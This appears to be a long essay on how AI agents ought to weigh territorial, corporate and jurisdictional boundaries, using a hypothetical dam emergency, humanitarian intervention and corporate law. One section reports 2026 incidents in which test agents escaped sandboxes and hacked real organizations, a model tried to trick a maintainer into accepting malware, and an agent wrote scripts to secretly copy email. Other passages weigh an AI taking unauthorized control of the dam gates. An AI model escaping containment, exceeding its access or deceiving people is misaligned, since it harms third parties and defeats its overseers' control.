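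The company also differs from Putnam because its dam is the source of the danger. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable for flooding a neighbour's mine when his reservoir burst, though he had not been careless himself. The people in the city are plausibly entitled not to be flooded by somebody else's dam, and the company's right to exclude would have to give way to that entitlement.

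The farmers' case is harder to answer, because opening the gates moves the danger onto people who did nothing to cause it. Payment can make up for lost crops but not for lost lives, so the city could open the gates only if no one was in the fields, and it should pay for the damage as the shipowner did in *Vincent*.

The agent may also be missing something, as it was with the seed trial. The company's engineers might be keeping the gates shut because moving them under this much pressure would break the dam. The agent should look for an operating manual or a former engineer, and leave the gates shut if it finds good evidence of this danger. Otherwise, most of these theories would let it open them as far as the emergency requires. However, Locke's and Kant's reasons for respecting owners concern people who work and make plans, and the owner here is a company.

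## The view that people come before states

Most theories of territory and property justify boundaries by what they do for people. Taken strictly, this means that a state's border has no moral weight of its own. It matters because it helps the people behind it live safely and run their own affairs, and it matters less when their own government endangers them. In *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, the legal philosopher Fernando Tesón assumes that a major purpose of states is to protect rights that people have simply as persons. He concludes that humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people in another country, is sometimes justified.

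Hardly anybody in this debate thinks that governments matter more than the governed. The dispute is over when outsiders may act on that.

### A people and its government

The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state's right not to be invaded comes from the rights of its members. Four critics replied that his theory protected tyrants, and he answered them in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980).

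He distinguishes the government from the state, which is the union of a people and its government. Foreigners know too little of a country's history and loyalties to judge that union, so they must presume that the people and government "fit" each other and that citizens would resist an invader. This presumption doesn't protect a tyrant from his own subjects, who may rebel. But their right to rebel doesn't pass to a foreign army, because they are also free not to rebel, whether out of caution, habit or loyalty.

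Walzer's example is Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in September 1978 and won in the summer of 1979. In between, they had to win over other groups by making commitments about the kind of government they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut that bargaining short and chosen the new government together with whichever rebels it favoured.

The presumption against intervention has exceptions. Foreigners may help a nation in active revolt against a state containing several nations, and may counter another power's intervention in a civil war. They may also intervene to stop a government from massacring or enslaving its people. Walzer added mass expulsion to these grounds in 1980, but ordinary oppression does not justify intervention.

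Charles Beitz, one of the four critics, denied that states resemble free persons. People are born into a state and few can easily leave, so hardly any government rules by consent. A government therefore can't object to foreign interference merely because the interference coerces people without their consent, since the government does the same. It has to show that its own coercion is better justified, which depends on how just its institutions are. Beitz still saw practical reasons against interfering with unjust states, chiefly that governments are seldom impartial judges of what foreigners need.

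David Luban, another of the four, would allow a proportionate war in defence of basic rights to security and subsistence. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, his reply to Walzer, he calls the nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict and repression. Such conflict and repression are a serious problem for the idea of fit, because if the police torture one minority while everybody else approves, it is unclear whose fit with the government foreigners should respect.

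Walzer replies that rights can be enforced only inside a political community that has come to recognize them. He tests this with an invented case in which Algeria has a brutal religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, once in the water supply, would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it. He accepts that this sounds paradoxical, since it gives Algerians a right to a state in which their rights are violated.

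Walzer's chemical sheds no blood and its effects are known in advance, so the remaining objection to using it is that Algerian politics belongs to Algerians. Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, found Walzer unclear about whether the fit between a government and its people is something foreigners must assume or a fact about the country. The difference matters a lot for an AI. A well-informed AI would have less reason to hold back if the problem is that foreigners know too little, but not if the problem is that the decision isn't theirs. An AI that talked a whole population into a new constitution, one conversation at a time, would be more like the chemical than an army, because it would shed no blood.

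### Sovereignty with conditions

International law has moved partway towards the critics' view. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its parties to prevent and punish genocide. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 obliges each party to respect the rights of everyone in its territory and under its jurisdiction. These treaties made a government's treatment of its own people a legal concern for other states, but neither created an exception to the rule against intervention.

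In 1999 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, challenged governments to find common ground on mass atrocities. Canada set up a commission, whose 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, described sovereignty as a duty to a population as well as a shield against outsiders. The report said other states have a fallback responsibility if a government cannot or will not protect its people, or is itself committing the atrocities. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* traces the idea to Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat and scholar.

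Heads of state adopted a narrower version at the 2005 World Summit. Paragraph 138 of its outcome document makes each state responsible for protecting its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Under paragraph 139, other states should first use peaceful means. If these are inadequate and the national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their people, states are prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case. This is a political commitment, though it rests on older legal duties, and it leaves the veto intact. It does not cover lesser abuses, such as jailing a few journalists.

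The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, applies the law to individuals. It can try even a head of state for the gravest crimes if national courts are unwilling or unable to, and in 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. But it has no police force, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

### Rwanda, Kosovo, Libya

The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the genocide began in April 1994, with a mandate to help carry out a peace agreement. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. In May the Council authorized 5,500 troops, but governments were slow to send them. In June it authorized a French-led operation. Rwandan rebels ended the genocide by winning the war in July. Estimates of the dead, most of them Tutsi, range from 500,000 to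 over a million.

Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the peacekeepers in Rwanda, believed that about 5,000 capable troops could have prevented much of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman calculated in 2000 that even a large American force, sent once Washington could have known that this was genocide, would have saved about 125,000 of some 500,000 Tutsi victims. The killing was faster than aircraft could deliver troops. Rescue may therefore achieve less than people hope, but his estimate is hardly a reason not to attempt it.

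NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from March 1999, without Security Council authorization, to stop Yugoslav attacks on the Albanian majority in the province of Kosovo. The conflict had killed perhaps 2,000 people before the bombing. During the bombing, Yugoslav forces drove out about 850,000 people and killed, by one statistical estimate, about 10,000 Albanians. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. Most of the refugees soon returned, and then many Serbs and Roma fled. Critics say that the bombing set off the worst of the expulsions, while defenders say that Yugoslavia had already begun them. An independent commission judged the war illegal but legitimate.

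In February 2011, during an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. On 17 March it authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but excluded an occupation force. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels win, and they killed Gaddafi in October.

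Kuperman argues in the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) that Libya's civil war was nearly over, with about 1,000 dead, when NATO intervened, and that the intervention prolonged it by seven months and caused at least 7,000 more deaths. He doubts that Gaddafi would have massacred the people of Benghazi, the rebels' last stronghold, because his forces had not done so in the cities they retook. In Misurata, only 30 of the 949 people wounded in the first seven weeks were women or children, which he takes as a sign that the army aimed at fighters. This is weak evidence, because the wounded men could have been unarmed protesters. Kuperman also thinks the hope of rescue encourages rebels to provoke atrocities.

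Jeangène Vilmer (2016), an adviser at the French foreign ministry, defends the operation in *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya*. He also puts the earlier toll at a minimum of 1,000, but says that Gaddafi had ordered attacks on protesters and publicly promised to "cleanse Libya house by house". The two differ mostly over what Gaddafi would have done in Benghazi, which nobody can now observe. The same is true of the 125,000 in Rwanda. An AI that acted on a forecast of atrocity might never find out whether the forecast was right.

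### Rescue as a pretext

Scholars from formerly colonized countries have been among the sharpest critics of humanitarian intervention. Makau Mutua, a Kenyan legal scholar, wrote in 2001 that the usual human rights story casts non-Western states as savages, their people as victims and Westerners as saviours. Mohammed Ayoob, an Indian-born political scientist, compared the new conditions on sovereignty to the "standard of civilization" that European empires had used to decide which countries' independence to recognize. Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan scholar, argued in 2009 that the language of protection turns citizens, who can claim rights, into wards who wait for a rescuer. He added that in practice protection is enforced only against weak states.

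Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, all on the Security Council in 2011, later said that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians in Libya to change the regime. Jeangène Vilmer disagrees, arguing that diplomats knew "all necessary measures" meant force and that most Council members had openly said Gaddafi must go. He questions some late strikes on forces too weak to threaten anyone, and thinks Libya gave Russia a useful argument for vetoing resolutions on Syria. Russia has since used the protection of civilians as a pretext itself, claiming genocide against Russian speakers when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for that claim.

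Opinion in formerly colonized countries is divided. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The decision rests with a body to which the target state belongs, which answers part of Mamdani's complaint.

### What an AI may refuse and what it may stop

Suppose an interior ministry orders an AI to search phone records and list people likely to join a banned protest. If the AI refuses, the ministry loses its help, but the refusal doesn't override anyone's choice about how the country is run. Walzer's presumption is against foreign military intervention, and it doesn't oblige anyone to help a tyrant.

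The request is realistic. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had wanted help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about agents that lack a human official's reasons to refuse also applies to coups. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has needed the help of soldiers and officials, whom AIs could replace. Kolt expects AI agents to help enforce law, but similarly warns that their ability to do so could undermine the rule of law as well as support it.

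Obeying the law would not be enough to protect people, since the ministry's order to list protesters may be legal under national law. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, but listing protesters often would not amount to either crime. On this view the AI should refuse anyway, because the list would harm the people the state exists to protect. The AI would still have to tell peaceful protesters from people planning a bombing, which is hard when its information comes from the ministry's own files.

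If the AI pretended to comply and returned false names, or stopped paying pensions until the ministry withdrew its order, it would be going beyond refusal and using its position to control the government. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, but should not resist by deception or sabotage. For now, Claude should also basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization.

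A resident might ask the AI for help with something her government forbids, such as reading banned news or leaving the country without the exit permit it denies her. The AI would be helping to break the state's rules, but at the request of someone those rules confine. The 1966 Covenant protects the freedom to leave any country and to seek information across frontiers, with exceptions for aims such as national security. So on this view the AI may help, after warning her of the risks, as long as the help doesn't endanger others. But she can't authorise it to overthrow the government on her neighbours' behalf, because she speaks only for herself.

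Suppose an AI could stop a massacre abroad by disabling an army's communications. Walzer's own exception would allow a foreign state to do this. Somebody who wants AIs to refuse can still object to an AI doing it, because a mistaken refusal usually causes a delay while a person does the work, whereas a mistaken attack may start a war.

Mistakes would also be common. Imagine that an AI watches 1,000 violent crackdowns, of which 10 will become massacres. It recognizes 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, so about 50 of its roughly 58 alarms are false. If it passes the alarms to people who can check them, catching the 9 massacres is worth the work of checking the false alarms. If it responds to every alarm by attacking, it attacks some 50 governments by mistake, and every government has reason to fear the AI and whoever built it.

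Rwanda is the hard case for this restraint. By May 1994 the facts were plain, and an AI that only refused and reported would have stood by during the killing, as governments did. The Security Council or a regional body could partly remedy this by authorizing an AI's action in advance, under conditions that people have agreed on. But vetoes would block authorization in some of the worst cases, and anyone who accepts the restraint has to accept the deaths that follow. That is hard to do on Luban's reasoning, which treats basic rights as claims on all of humanity.

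### The dam

On this view, the disputed border and the company's ownership matter only for what they do for people. If opening the gates wouldn't break the dam, keeping them shut would protect nobody's life. Both governments claiming the valley exist to protect people, and neither has an interest that could justify the deaths downstream.

Opening the gates is still an intervention, but most of the reasons for restraint abroad are weak here. The agent would not be choosing anyone's government, the effect would end within days, and engineers can check a flood forecast against the river, while nobody could check Gaddafi's intentions that way. So the agent should seek an order from the city's officials. If no one answers in time, the evidence is strong and the fields are empty, it may open the gates as far as necessary.

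If a farmer is still there and nobody can reach him, people who hold this view disagree about what to do. Those who want as few rights violated as possible would open the gates and let one person drown to save many. Walzer treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to protect the rights of others. On his view, the agent must leave the gates shut until the farmer is safe.

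## Whether a firm has a boundary of its own

Anyone who thinks a national border matters only for what it does for people will probably say the same about a company's boundary. A company's boundary is also harder to locate than a state's. It could be drawn around what the company owns, whom it employs, what it knows or which computer systems it locks, and these boundaries often differ. For example, a restaurant chain may rent its buildings, hire its cooks through an agency and keep its recipes on another company's servers.

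Apple and OpenAI are in court partly over such a mismatch. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that an employee who later joined OpenAI had downloaded dozens of files about unreleased products before he left Apple. OpenAI rejected the accusations and has since sued Apple. According to The Insider's *OpenAI подала в суд на Apple, обвинив её в краже коммерческой тайны*, OpenAI claims that Apple encouraged staff to keep work files on their own devices and cloud accounts, then accused them of theft because the files were still there after they left. If one of those former employees asked an AI to sort the files on his phone, the AI might read Apple's trade secrets even though the phone belongs to him.

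### Why firms end where they do

The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need on a market. He answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find suppliers, haggle, and write and enforce contracts, and a manager who can tell an employee what to do avoids some of this. But managers waste more and make more mistakes as a firm grows. A firm therefore stops growing roughly where doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it from somebody else.

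Oliver Williamson, writing mostly from the 1970s on, explained which tasks are expensive to buy from another firm. They are the ones that require investments worth much more in one relationship than in any other, such as a power station built next to a particular coal mine. The station's owner can choose among mines before building, but afterwards depends on one mine, whose owner can demand a higher price. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the two sides either write a very elaborate one or merge.

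A merger doesn't end haggling, however, since the mine's manager can still bargain as an employee. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in papers of 1986 and 1990 that a merger changes who controls the assets in situations the contract doesn't cover. They treat a firm as a set of assets under common ownership.

Suppose a supplier can spend 50 learning to shape parts for one carmaker on a special machine. The parts are worth 80 to the carmaker, and the two agree on a price only after the supplier has spent the money. If the carmaker owns the machine, the supplier has nothing to fall back on, so it gets at most half of the 80 and won't spend the 50. If the supplier owns the machine and could earn 30 by making parts for others, Nash's formula gives it that 30 plus half of the remaining value, for a total of 55, and it goes ahead. But the carmaker now gets only 25, so it has less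 reason to make investments of its own. Owning an asset strengthens one party's bargaining position and weakens the other's, and on this theory the boundaries of firms fall where ownership best balances the two parties' incentives to invest.

This gives an AI a reason to leave a firm's assets alone even when taking control of them would damage nothing. Taking control of the machine would shift every later bargain, much as seizing a strip of the gas field would. But none of the three theories gives the firm an interest of its own. They explain the firm's boundary by how it serves the people who trade, and Coase's version implies that the boundary will move if AI agents make it cheap to find suppliers and draft contracts.

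### The legal edge

The law defines a firm's boundary more sharply. In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London boot maker, sold his business to a company whose only shareholders were himself, his wife and five of their children. He held all but six of about 20,000 shares, and the company owed him £10,000, secured on its assets. When it failed soon afterwards, its liquidator argued that the company was not really separate from Salomon and that he should pay its debts. In *Salomon v. Salomon & Co.* (1897) the House of Lords held that the company was a separate legal person, so Salomon did not owe its debts and his secured loan ranked ahead of the ordinary creditors' claims.

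The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000) that protecting a company's property from its shareholders' personal creditors matters more than limited liability, which protects the shareholders' own property from the company's creditors.

Suppose Ann owns all the shares in a bakery company. The company owes a flour mill 100, and Ann personally owes a bank 100. Apart from her shares, she has 40. The table shows what each creditor collects if both debts fall due at the same time.

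| | Company has 120 | Company has 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mill, if the company is separate | 100 | 20 |
| Bank, if the company is separate | 60 | 40 |
| Each of them, if the law pools everything | 80 | 30 |

If the company has 120, the mill takes its 100 first. The bank can take Ann's shares, but they entitle it only to the remaining 20, which it adds to her 40. If the company has 20, the mill gets only that, because limited liability protects Ann's 40.

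A supplier could agree to limited liability in its own contract. But to protect the company's assets by contract, Ann would need a waiver from everybody who might ever lend her money. A company with 10,000 shareholders would need waivers from all of their creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded that only the law can provide this protection on any large scale. The protection also lets the mill judge the risk of lending by looking at the bakery, without investigating Ann's private debts.

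The separation between a company and its shareholders also applies across borders. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain, and Belgium said most of its shareholders were Belgian. Spanish courts declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not bring the claim. Harm to the company had cost the shareholders money, but the rights Spain had allegedly infringed were the company's, and Canada was the state entitled to protect them. Belgium could have sued if Spain had interfered with the shareholders' own rights, such as the right to vote or receive dividends.

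Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, usually because someone has used the company to evade a duty. In *Jones v. Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell a house transferred it to a company he controlled, and an English court ordered both of them to complete the sale. The UK Supreme Court's leading judgment in *Prest v. Petrodel* (2013) limits this to people who deliberately evade an existing obligation. American courts disregard the separation somewhat more readily, but they also require more than a company that has few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian.

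Limited liability is worst for people like the pedestrian. The flour mill can charge more or refuse credit, but someone hit by a taxi never had the chance to bargain.

### A living system or a legal device

Critch's formal definition of a boundary requires a system to make decisions that keep it going, and many firms do this better than most things people have built. They replace their staff, repair their equipment and outlive their founders. In *Toward a critical study of boundaries in and around organizations*, Dobusch, Islam and colleagues (2025) describe drawing a line between inside and outside as part of what brings an organization into existence, which would make a firm's boundary more than a label.

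A firm's judgments can also differ from those of most of its members. Suppose the dam company has three directors, who agree to close the dam for repairs if it is cracked and the company can afford the work, but not otherwise. The first director thinks both are true. The second thinks the dam is cracked but the company can't afford the repair, and the third thinks the company can afford it but the dam isn't cracked. Most directors therefore think the dam is cracked, and most think the company can afford the repair, yet two of the three vote against closing. If the company has to give its regulator a consistent account, it must take a position that most of its directors reject on at least one point. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that some organizations are agents in their own right.

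That a firm maintains itself doesn't mean anyone owes it respect for its own sake, since a drug cartel maintains itself too. List and Pettit think groups should have rights only as far as this serves individual people. A firm's legal boundary is also a poor match for the organization that maintains itself, because a shell company with no staff is as much a legal person as Toyota, while a factory with 5,000 workers may be only a department. Salib and Goldstein describe corporations as non-human agents whose goals are misaligned with people's, yet the law gives them rights, which suggests that it doesn't do so for the corporations' own sake.

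Focusing on people instead can also weaken the case for a firm's boundary. Dobusch and colleagues stress that boundaries can protect people or exclude them, and that some people mostly face boundaries set by others. One study they introduce found that managers at Indian microfinance lenders described field work as unsafe and too demanding for women, which kept women out of those jobs and at home.

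The legal-device view seems to better explain why firms matter. But it gives an outsider less freedom than one might expect, because nearly every firm has employees, customers and lenders, and the outsider can't see what each of them stands to lose.

### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the test's answers.

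The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and did little known harm to customers. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on its other customer-facing models and data. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

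OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, four of which affected the same organization. The test scenario was fictional, but the environment was connected to the real internet. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Two of the organizations had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic did not publicly name the organizations, so outsiders can hardly judge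 the harm.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists two similar cases. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in both cases. Agents also reached some government systems, which raises the question of national borders as well.

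Even if firms matter only through people, the Hugging Face intrusion was not minor, because the agents had no permission to find out whose data they would reach, and Hugging Face had to investigate some 17,600 of their actions. The view that a firm deserves respect for its own sake is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's agreement in September to buy all of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Few people would say that the sale violates Hugging Face's boundary if its owners agree, though nobody thinks an owner could rightfully sell a person.

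OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and closer control of its agents. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests and notified the organizations, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A public-interest law group sued OpenAI at the end of September. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The day after the suit, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. It has since sought testimony from Anthropic executives, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*.

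On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, while only 27 cases were public. Not all of these were successful attacks. The state also alleges that in September an agent left its test environment after OpenAI had tightened security, and that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected this. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

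The AI agents are not defendants in California's lawsuit against OpenAI because they are not legal persons. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the defendants as OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, with room for 100 others, so the state will have to show which entity did what. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the security researcher Schneier compares an agent to a dog whose owner is responsible when it bites.

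Anthropic said on 23 October that its Mythos 5 model had tried over the summer to trick a software project's human maintainer into accepting malware, and that the model was very hard to stop even after Anthropic told it that real developers were involved. So telling a model where a boundary lies may not be enough to keep it from crossing that boundary. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

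### The access test

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court had to decide what counts as exceeding access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a database of licence plates, which his department allowed him to search only for police work. He took money to look up a plate for an acquaintance, who was working with the FBI.

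The Court ruled 6 to 3 that Van Buren had not broken this law. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, the question is whether a person may enter a system at all and, once inside, whether a particular file or database is off limits. Van Buren was entitled to enter the database, so his bad motive didn't matter under the Act. The majority feared that if motive counted, an employee who read the news on a work computer might be a criminal. The dissenters compared him to a parking attendant, who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

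Unauthorized access is easy to establish in the Hugging Face case, since nobody had let the agents in. Intent is harder to establish, because the Act punishes intentional access and the people running the tests did not plan the break-in. California's nuisance claim relies instead on the danger that OpenAI's testing created.

The test is also too permissive as a rule for an AI's conduct. Suppose a company gives an agent its payroll records so that it can pay salaries, and the agent searches them for employees who might be about to quit. The company gave the agent access to the records, so this probably isn't hacking under *Van Buren*, though it may well break privacy or employment law. Duettmann's principle of least authority would prevent the search by limiting the agent's rights to what paying salaries requires.

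### The dam

*Van Buren* left open whether a contract or policy alone can put part of a computer system off limits. Here, only the terms on which the company gave the city the data link keep the city away from the controls. The American statute in that case might not apply to a dam abroad, but either way the company hasn't consented to the city using the controls.

Both views of the firm give some reason to take control of the gates without permission if that could save the dam. If a firm deserves respect as a system that keeps itself going, the collapse of its dam threatens that system more than an hour of unauthorized control would. If a firm matters only because of the people behind it, the shareholders, staff and lenders probably want the dam to survive too. Neither reason holds if moving the gates might break the dam.

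Limited liability is another reason not to rely on a lawsuit afterwards. If the flood does $2 billion of damage and the company has $50 million left, the victims can recover only 2.5 percent of their losses from the company, and normally nothing from its shareholders. The city is more likely to be able to pay for any damage its agent does to the dam.

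## Which law governs when jurisdictions overlap or are disputed

In 2002 a British couple, Linda and David Orams, bought land in northern Cyprus and built a villa on it. Turkey had invaded that part of the island in 1974, and only Turkey recognizes the state that governs it. Under the law of the Republic of Cyprus, which governs the south, the land still belonged to Meletis Apostolides, whose family had fled the invasion. A court in the south ordered the couple to demolish the villa and give the land back, and in 2010 the English Court of Appeal held that Apostolides could enforce that order in England.

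Suppose the couple had asked an AI agent to arrange for a swimming pool. The agent would be improving its clients' garden under northern law but digging up somebody else's land under southern law. It couldn't decide what to do by following a rule to respect property boundaries, because the two laws differ on who may give permission. The same conflict can arise when a person holds two nationalities, or when an act begins in one country and does harm in another.

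### Places that two governments claim

Title is the legal right to a territory, effective control is actual power over it, and recognition is another government's acceptance of a claim to it. One state usually has all three. France, for example, has title to Normandy and governs it, and no other government objects. In the following four places, no single state has all three.

| Place | Who governs it | Who has title | What other governments accept |
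|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russia, since 2014 | Ukraine | Most accept Ukraine's title, and 100 states voted in the UN General Assembly in 2014 against recognizing any change |
| Western Sahara | Morocco governs about four fifths, and the Polisario independence movement holds the rest | Unsettled, because the people of this former Spanish colony have never voted on its future | The United States accepts Morocco's claim, while the African Union counts a Sahrawi republic among its members |
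| Kashmir | India, Pakistan and China each govern a part | India and Pakistan each claim all or most of it | Most expect the parties to settle it themselves |
| Taiwan | An elected government in Taipei | Beijing claims it, and Japan gave it up in a 1951 treaty that didn't name a recipient | Most recognize Beijing as China's government, but many stop short of endorsing its claim to Taiwan |

If an AI always obeyed whoever controlled a territory, it would start helping a conqueror as soon as the fighting stopped. Going only by legal title would leave it with no answer in Kashmir, where title is disputed, and in Crimea it would have to refuse to deal with the only officials who can repair a water main. Governments also differ on whose claims they recognize. The United States recognizes Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, but in October 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the EU's approval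 of farming and fishing deals with Morocco because the people of Western Sahara had not consented to them. An American agent and a European one could therefore disagree about who may sell the territory's fish.

International law deals with part of the problem by dividing authority over occupied land. The occupier does not gain sovereignty, but the Hague Regulations of 1907 require it to keep public order and, unless absolutely prevented, to respect the laws already in force. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids it to deport residents or move its own civilians in. So an AI agent at the waterworks in occupied Melitopol could take the occupier's orders about pumping and repairs, since the residents need water, but it should refuse an order to transfer a refugee's flat to a newcomer from Russia.

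Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, no state may recognize as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, or help to maintain it. The International Court of Justice described a similar duty in 1971, when it advised that South Africa was holding Namibia illegally. It made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring these would only hurt the inhabitants. By that reasoning, an agent could accept a birth certificate from a Russian registry in Crimea but reject the sale of a confiscated house. A Crimean business licence is harder to classify, because it helps the shopkeeper but its fees go to the occupier.

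These duties bind states, so they reach a private company's agent mainly through national laws such as sanctions. They also presuppose that someone took the land unlawfully, and in Kashmir India and Pakistan each accuse the other of doing so. The Simla Agreement of 1972 is a more useful model there. In it, the two countries agreed to respect a line of control without giving up their claims to what lay beyond it. The arrangement is fragile, and in April 2025 Pakistan reserved the right to suspend it. Similarly, the United States doesn't recognize Taiwan as a state, but a 1979 statute applies American laws about foreign countries to it. An agent could likewise apply Taiwanese contract law to a sale in Taipei without taking a position on who has sovereignty over the island.

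### Laws that reach abroad

Two countries' laws can also apply to the same act when nobody disputes a border. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, where no state has territory. Eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him.

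The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927, drawing a distinction that lawyers still use. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But within its own territory, it has wide freedom to apply its laws to things people did elsewhere, unless some rule forbids it. The Court treated a ship as its flag state's territory, so the deaths aboard the Turkish ship had in effect happened in Turkey. A Turkish warship could not have sent an officer aboard the *Lotus* to collect evidence, but a Turkish court could try Demons once he was ashore.

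The judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided the case. The majority had more support than the vote suggests, because *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, written by the American judge, objected only to a Turkish provision for punishing foreigners who harm Turks abroad. States later reversed the result for collisions by treaty. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own country may prosecute. The broader distinction survived. On this reasoning, an AI agent may help a prosecutor draft charges over a killing abroad, but it may not search a foreign ship for the prosecutor without the flag state's permission. How this applies to data on a foreign server is disputed.

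The *Lotus* judgment relied on where the harm occurred, and American courts built a wider rule on the same idea. In *Alcoa* (1945), an appeals court held that American competition law covered a cartel that foreign companies had formed abroad, if they meant to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine. In 2017 the EU's highest court accepted a version that covers foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects. A large company's decision can have such effects in dozens of countries, each of which may then claim to regulate it.

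Often a company can comply with overlapping laws by obeying the stricter one. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London insurers argued that British law allowed conduct that American law forbade. The US Supreme Court saw no conflict, because British law didn't require that conduct.

Sanctions can create a conflict between laws that caution won't resolve. Ordinary American sanctions forbid Americans to trade with a target such as Iran. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who trade with it, usually with loss of access to American banks or customers. The EU responded in 1996 with a blocking statute, which it extended in 2018 after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with listed American laws unless the European Commission authorizes them to. China adopted blocking rules in 2021.

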